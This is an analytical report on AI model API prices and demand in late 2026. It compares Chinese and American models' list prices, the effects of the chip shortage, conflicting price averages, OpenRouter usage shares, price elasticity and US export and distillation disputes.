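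When chips are short, customers often notice slower service first. In Openzeka's test, a single K3 user got 101 tokens per second and waited 0.07 seconds for the first one. With 64 users on the server, each got 27 tokens per second and waited 0.7 seconds. Beyond that point a company has to limit use or turn customers away, as Moonshot did in July when it paused new subscriptions. The alternative is to reduce demand by charging more, as DeepSeek does at peak hours.

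Demand for Chinese models grew much faster in 2026 than companies could add chips. ByteDance's daily token count more than tripled in six months. Coding agents use very long prompts, which especially strained cache memory. New flagship models also needed more hardware. K3's weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes.

China's largest companies were spending heavily to catch up. Huxiu reports that Alibaba's capital spending in the second quarter rose 75% from a year earlier to ¥67.7 billion, and Tencent's rose 176% to ¥52.8 billion. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI, and Tencent raised nearly HK$12 billion by selling part of its stake in the video company Kuaishou. Tencent attributed its increase mainly to large prepayments for computing equipment, so some of that money had probably not yet produced working servers. A November 2026 American rule on renting chips abroad then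 threatened to make the shortage worse.

The shortage explains the summer's price increases better than rising costs do. DeepSeek was earning several times its running costs before August, so it didn't need higher prices to keep its API business profitable. But if its machines were full, keeping prices low would have gained it few customers. Semafor's *DeepSeek warns of price increase* (2026) described the announcement as a sign that Chinese companies needed to make money. A shortage made it easier to do so because rivals had little capacity to serve customers who left.

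After the price increase, DeepSeek's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in September, more than double its level a few months earlier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*, which attributes the growth to both the higher prices and the models' popularity. V4.1 Flash's small price cut is also consistent with a shortage of computing capacity, because a model that needs less memory per customer lets the same machines serve more people.

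Not every Chinese seller raised prices in response to the chip shortage, and some may not have been short of chips. Xiaomi and Meituan were still selling cheaply in September. They had fewer established API customers than DeepSeek or ByteDance and may have preferred low prices to idle machines.

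## October to December 2026: current prices, what buyers pay and who gets access

In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. In *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026*, Blanco (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 29 October and attributes them to the sellers' own pages. Those prices are plausible, since GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5 already cost $2 and $10 in September. Moonshot's newest Kimi model was therefore no cheaper per token than these mid-tier American models.

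Kimi K3.1 Pro could cost more than GPT-6.1 Sol for agents. Moonshot charged $0.20 per million tokens for cache hits, while OpenAI charged $0.10. If 89% of tokens were cache hits, 10% new input and 1% output, K3.1 Pro would average $0.48 per million tokens and GPT-6.1 Sol $0.39. Blanco also lists a cache-hit price of $0.10 for Sonnet 5.5, but Anthropic's usual rate of a tenth of the input price would make it $0.20.

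### List prices

The table gives the latest prices per million tokens and their dates. The Seed prices are copied from a comparison site, modelcompare.dev's *ByteDance (Doubao)* (2026), while the Opus and Fable prices come from Anthropic's price page. The Gemini price comes from EconoTimes' *Google Debuts Gemini 4 Neon With a Combined 1 Million-Token Window* (2026). Most of the rest come from Blanco.

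| Model | Date | Input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Lite | 12 November | $0.09 | $0.51 | $0.20 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 29 October | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 29 October | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.53 |
| Seed2.1 Turbo | 12 November | $0.35 | $1.77 | $0.71 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 12 November | $0.45 | $2.24 | $0.90 |
| Seed Evolving | 12 November | $0.88 | $4.42 | $1.77 |
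| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | 29 October | $1.32 | $3.96 | $1.98 |
| GLM-5.3 | 29 October | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Beijing | 29 October | $1.65 | $4.95 | $2.48 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 29 October | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 October | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 October | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Early December | $4 | $20 | $8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Early December | $8 | $40 | $16 |
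| Gemini 4 Neon | 19 November | From $3 | – | – |

DeepSeek's off-peak rates are half those in the table. Some of the models in the table soon had successors. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in mid-November, and OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* lists GLM-5.4 and MiniMax M4 as new in early December.

In November, shortly before its scheduled retirement, Seed2.0 Pro was still at its February price for short prompts, apart from the exchange rate. Converted at ¥6.79 to the dollar, Seed Evolving, which ByteDance updates several times a month, costs ¥6 and ¥30, the same as Seed2.1 Pro in June. Turbo's prices come to ¥2.4 and ¥12 at that rate, a fifth below its June list price. ByteDance may have cut the price, or the comparison site may have picked up a reseller's discount.

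Other Chinese prices moved in both directions. MiniMax made a 50% discount on its M3 model permanent. Moonshot announced that on 31 October it would stop selling its older K2 models to new customers, including K2.6 at $0.95 and $4. *Alibaba quietly tripled DeepSeek prices* (Calloway, 2026), from a newsletter with its own price tracker, reports that Alibaba raised the output price of the DeepSeek V4-Flash model it hosts from $0.40 to $1.32 in October. DeepSeek had charged $1.32 at peak hours since August, so Alibaba was probably matching that price.

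Alibaba's flagship now costs only moderately more abroad than in China. At the usual blend, Qwen3.8-Max costs 21% more in Singapore than in Beijing, while the older Qwen-Max costs 4.6 times its Beijing price there.

OpenAI had promised to keep GPT-5.6 Sol at its promotional price of $4 and $20 for at least three months, a period that ended on 21 November. By then GPT-6.1 Sol cost half as much, so a return to $5 and $30 would have affected only customers who stayed with the older model.

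### The gap since February

ByteDance's top price has nearly doubled since February, while most competing American models have become cheaper. The next table shows each American model's price as a multiple of the price of ByteDance's best model, at the usual blend. Google's row compares input prices only.

| Seller | February, against Seed2.0 Pro | Latest, against Seed Evolving |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's flagship | Opus 4.5: 10.8 times | Fable 5.2: 9.0 times |
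| Anthropic's Opus | Opus 4.5: 10.8 times | Opus 5.5: 4.5 times |
| Anthropic's Sonnet | Sonnet 4.5: 6.5 times | Sonnet 5.5: 2.3 times |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 5.2 times | GPT-6.1 Sol: 2.3 times |
| Google, input only | Gemini 3 Pro: 4.3 times | Gemini 4 Neon: 3.4 times |

ByteDance's "tenth of the price" claim is now close to true only against Fable 5.2, which belongs to a more expensive class of model than Anthropic sold in February. A buyer who chooses Seed Evolving over Sonnet 5.5 saves 56%, compared with 85% for the same kind of choice in February. The OpenAI row overstates the change because GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's flagship, while GPT-6.1 Sol ranks below Astra.

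Even against Fable, the gap is much smaller for cached text. A cache hit costs $0.20 with Fable 5.2 and about $0.18 at Seed2.1 Pro's June rate. With the heavily cached mix that ByteDance used in its advertising, Fable would cost $1.38 per million tokens, a little under five times Seed2.1 Pro's $0.29, not counting Anthropic's charge for storing the text.

### Two averages that moved in opposite directions

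On 23 October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, reported that model prices in China had almost doubled. Its average price rose from ¥6.8 in the second half of 2025 to ¥13.46 in 2026, according to The Paper's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026). A month later, EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the token-weighted average price had dropped 39% since October, while spending had grown by only 8%.

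CAICT monitored models from January to August and converted the sellers' different pricing schemes to a common basis. The Paper doesn't mention any weighting by use, so each model probably counts equally. An unweighted average rises when a company launches an expensive model, even if hardly anyone buys it. Kimi K3, at a blended ¥40, would have raised the average this way in July. Seed2.1 and DeepSeek's August price increase also fell within the period.

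The CAICT report also gives an average of ¥117.8 (about $17) for typical foreign models released in 2026, nearly nine times the Chinese average. The $17 average is well above GPT-5.5's usual blended price of $11.25, so CAICT's formula may give more weight to output. Its averages are better for tracking change over time than for estimating a bill.

EconoTimes doesn't name a source for the November figures, but they almost certainly come from the bank JPMorgan, which tracks paid use on OpenRouter. 赵's *AI需求分化* describes JPMorgan's September edition, which has the same measures, including rents for the same three Nvidia chips and spot prices for the same two types of memory. EconoTimes published its article on 26 November, so its figures can't cover the whole month.

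The two averages cover different periods and markets, but the dates can't explain why they disagree. JPMorgan's weighted price was already 55% lower in September than a year earlier, while CAICT's average nearly doubled over much of that time. The more likely reasons are that OpenRouter's customers buy models from many countries and that JPMorgan weights each model by its use.

### How an average falls when no price does

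Suppose there are only two models, Model A at $4 per million tokens and Model B at $0.20. In October, customers buy 40 million tokens from A and 60 million from B. The table shows October and three possible versions of November.

| Case | Tokens from A | Tokens from B | Total bill | Average paid | Average of list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 40 million | 60 million | $172 | $1.72 | $2.10 |
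| Customers add cheap work | 40 million | 139 million | $188 | $1.05 | $2.10 |
| Customers move half of A's work to B | 20 million | 80 million | $96 | $0.96 | $2.10 |
| Customers add cheap work; prices rise to $5 and $0.30 | 40 million | 139 million | $242 | $1.35 | $2.65 |

In the second row, use grows by 79%, the average price falls by 39% and spending rises by 9%, which almost exactly matches the figures for November. Neither seller has changed its price and no customer has left Model A. In the last row, both sellers raise their prices, yet the average price paid is 21% lower than in October. An unweighted average like the one CAICT seems to use would rise by 26% in the same month.

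List prices on OpenRouter held fairly steady in November. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked the daily prices of 374 paid models and found that 83% of them stayed at the same price all month. There were 129 cuts and 123 rises, and about half of these changes returned a model to a price from the previous 30 days.

A count of price changes gives a little-used model as much weight as DeepSeek's, so it can't rule out one important cut. But EconoTimes reports higher use of two cheap models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and a newer version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Growing use of cheap models probably explains most of the fall in November. In September, JPMorgan found both causes, as customers used more of the cheap models and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol also became cheaper.

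*OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) found that 97% of the 732 price changes between late August and mid-November were to open-weight models. Only 6% of closed models changed price, so a company that used the same closed model all autumn would usually have seen no change in its rates.

Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* estimates the going rate by blending prices from makers of closed and open models. 中财网's *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (2026) reports that an index with the same name, presumably this one, fell 7% in a week to $0.89 per million tokens in early November. That is about half the blended list price of Seed Evolving.

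Companies that run open-weight models on rented chips faced rising costs. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. An Nvidia B200 rented for an average of $5.70 an hour in September, according to 赵, and the rent rose 10.9% in November, according to EconoTimes. SemiAnalysis had assumed a rent of $1.95 an hour when it calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro could cost as little as $0.20 per million tokens. At September's rent, the same calculation gives nearly $0.60.

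### Did buyers switch to Chinese models?

Usage on OpenRouter shifted sharply toward Chinese models over the past year. In the first week of December 2025, the platform's nine leading models all came from xAI, Anthropic or Google. In the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, seven of the top ten were Chinese and processed 166 trillion tokens, about 66% of the platform's total, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek，刷新纪录* (2026). The three American models in the top ten had about 7%. Models outside the top ten had the remaining 27%, which Yicai does not break down by country.

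Much of this lead comes from the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which processed 100 trillion tokens that week. The other Chinese models in the top ten had about 43% of the remaining traffic.

The ranking can also change quickly. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported a 6.7% drop in the leading Chinese models' traffic in the week before that record. In the week to 7 December, OpenRouter's ranking shows the DeepSeek model down 28% and Hy4 Flash down 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 rose 46%. No ByteDance model was in the top ten for the week or the month.

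OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. Its figures leave out purchases directly from AI companies and through large cloud providers, as well as chat apps and models that companies run themselves. Its customers can use many models through one account, so they can switch more easily than a bank with a yearly contract. The platform also ranks free models alongside paid ones.

In September, closed models such as GPT and Claude accounted for 27% of tokens on OpenRouter but 72% of spending, according to 赵. A token from a closed model therefore cost about seven times as much on average as one from an open model. Four of the five models that earned the most were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the first three of which are from OpenAI's or Anthropic's top ranges. The fifth, Tencent's Hy4 preview, was the only one also in the top five by tokens.

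Anthropic's sales are further evidence that many buyers stayed. Its revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the company's share-listing document, cited in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026). DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months was about $70 million.

Several American companies have used Chinese models. Coinbase's chief executive said the company halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM (Gordon, 2026, *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*). Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi, and Airbnb used Qwen for customer service. During one week in July, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American companies bought through OpenRouter.

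Companies are more likely to publicise a successful switch than a failed one. Some of these customers also paid the Chinese developers no per-token fees. Airbnb, for example, said it used a limited number of Chinese models, all open-weight and run by approved providers in the United States.

### How strongly buyers respond to price

The best test is a price cut on models that otherwise stay the same. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, an August study by OpenRouter, found that the combined share of OpenRouter's tokens going to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna rose from 0.7% to 7.8% when the two models became cheaper. Other companies lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from competitors.

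The comparison is between two consecutive periods, with no group of customers who kept paying the old price. Other companies were also releasing models and changing prices at the time, which could have affected the result. Still, an elevenfold increase in share is hard to explain without the discount. The increase also suggests that many OpenRouter customers wanted a cheap model from any country, since this time they moved towards an American one.

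Broader studies estimate elasticity, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If elasticity is 1, a price cut leaves total spending unchanged. OpenRouter's own estimate fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). In the four weeks to mid-November, use rose 39% and spending hardly changed.

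Tunguz, a venture capitalist, gives a much higher figure of 4.3 for customers of Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards. Over the period he studied, they used 11.1 times as many tokens and spent 4.7 times as much. His estimate assumes that the price fell by 43%, but those two figures imply a fall of 58%. The elasticity would then be

ln(11.1) / ln(11.1 / 4.7) = 2.8

Even 2.8 is probably too high as a measure of how buyers react to price. Companies would have used more tokens in 2026 even at constant prices, because models improved and agents became common. The average price also falls when customers choose cheaper models, so it is partly a result of their behaviour. Tunguz acknowledges that Ramp's card payment data misses large direct contracts and purchases through cloud marketplaces, where Anthropic makes nearly half of its revenue.

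### Chips, distillation and access

Chinese companies may find it harder to serve all these customers. Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is the worst case, and licences or Chinese chips could reduce the effect. American companies that host Kimi's open weights for their own customers should be able to continue. ByteDance looks more exposed, because its international cloud runs Seed models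 in Malaysia and nobody else can host them.

Any loss of rented chips would worsen a shortage that customers in China could already notice. CAICT found that the average wait for a model's first token rose from 0.78 seconds in 2025 to 1.26 seconds in August 2026, though once models began to answer, they generated text about twice as fast as the year before. CAICT attributes the longer waits to larger models, longer prompts and heavier use.

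A second dispute is about distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

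Distillation lowers the cost of developing a good model but not the cost of running it. If American companies managed to stop it, existing Chinese models would cost no more to serve. Their successors might improve more slowly or need more research spending, which the developers would have to recover.

American buyers of Chinese models also face political scrutiny. Congress is investigating the use of Chinese models by companies including Airbnb and Cursor, Gordon reports. Foreign buyers of American models worry about losing access. In June, American officials briefly cut off some users outside the United States, and some foreign nationals, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 a few days later and used the episode to promote it. The company has since been offering governments models they can run on their own hardware.
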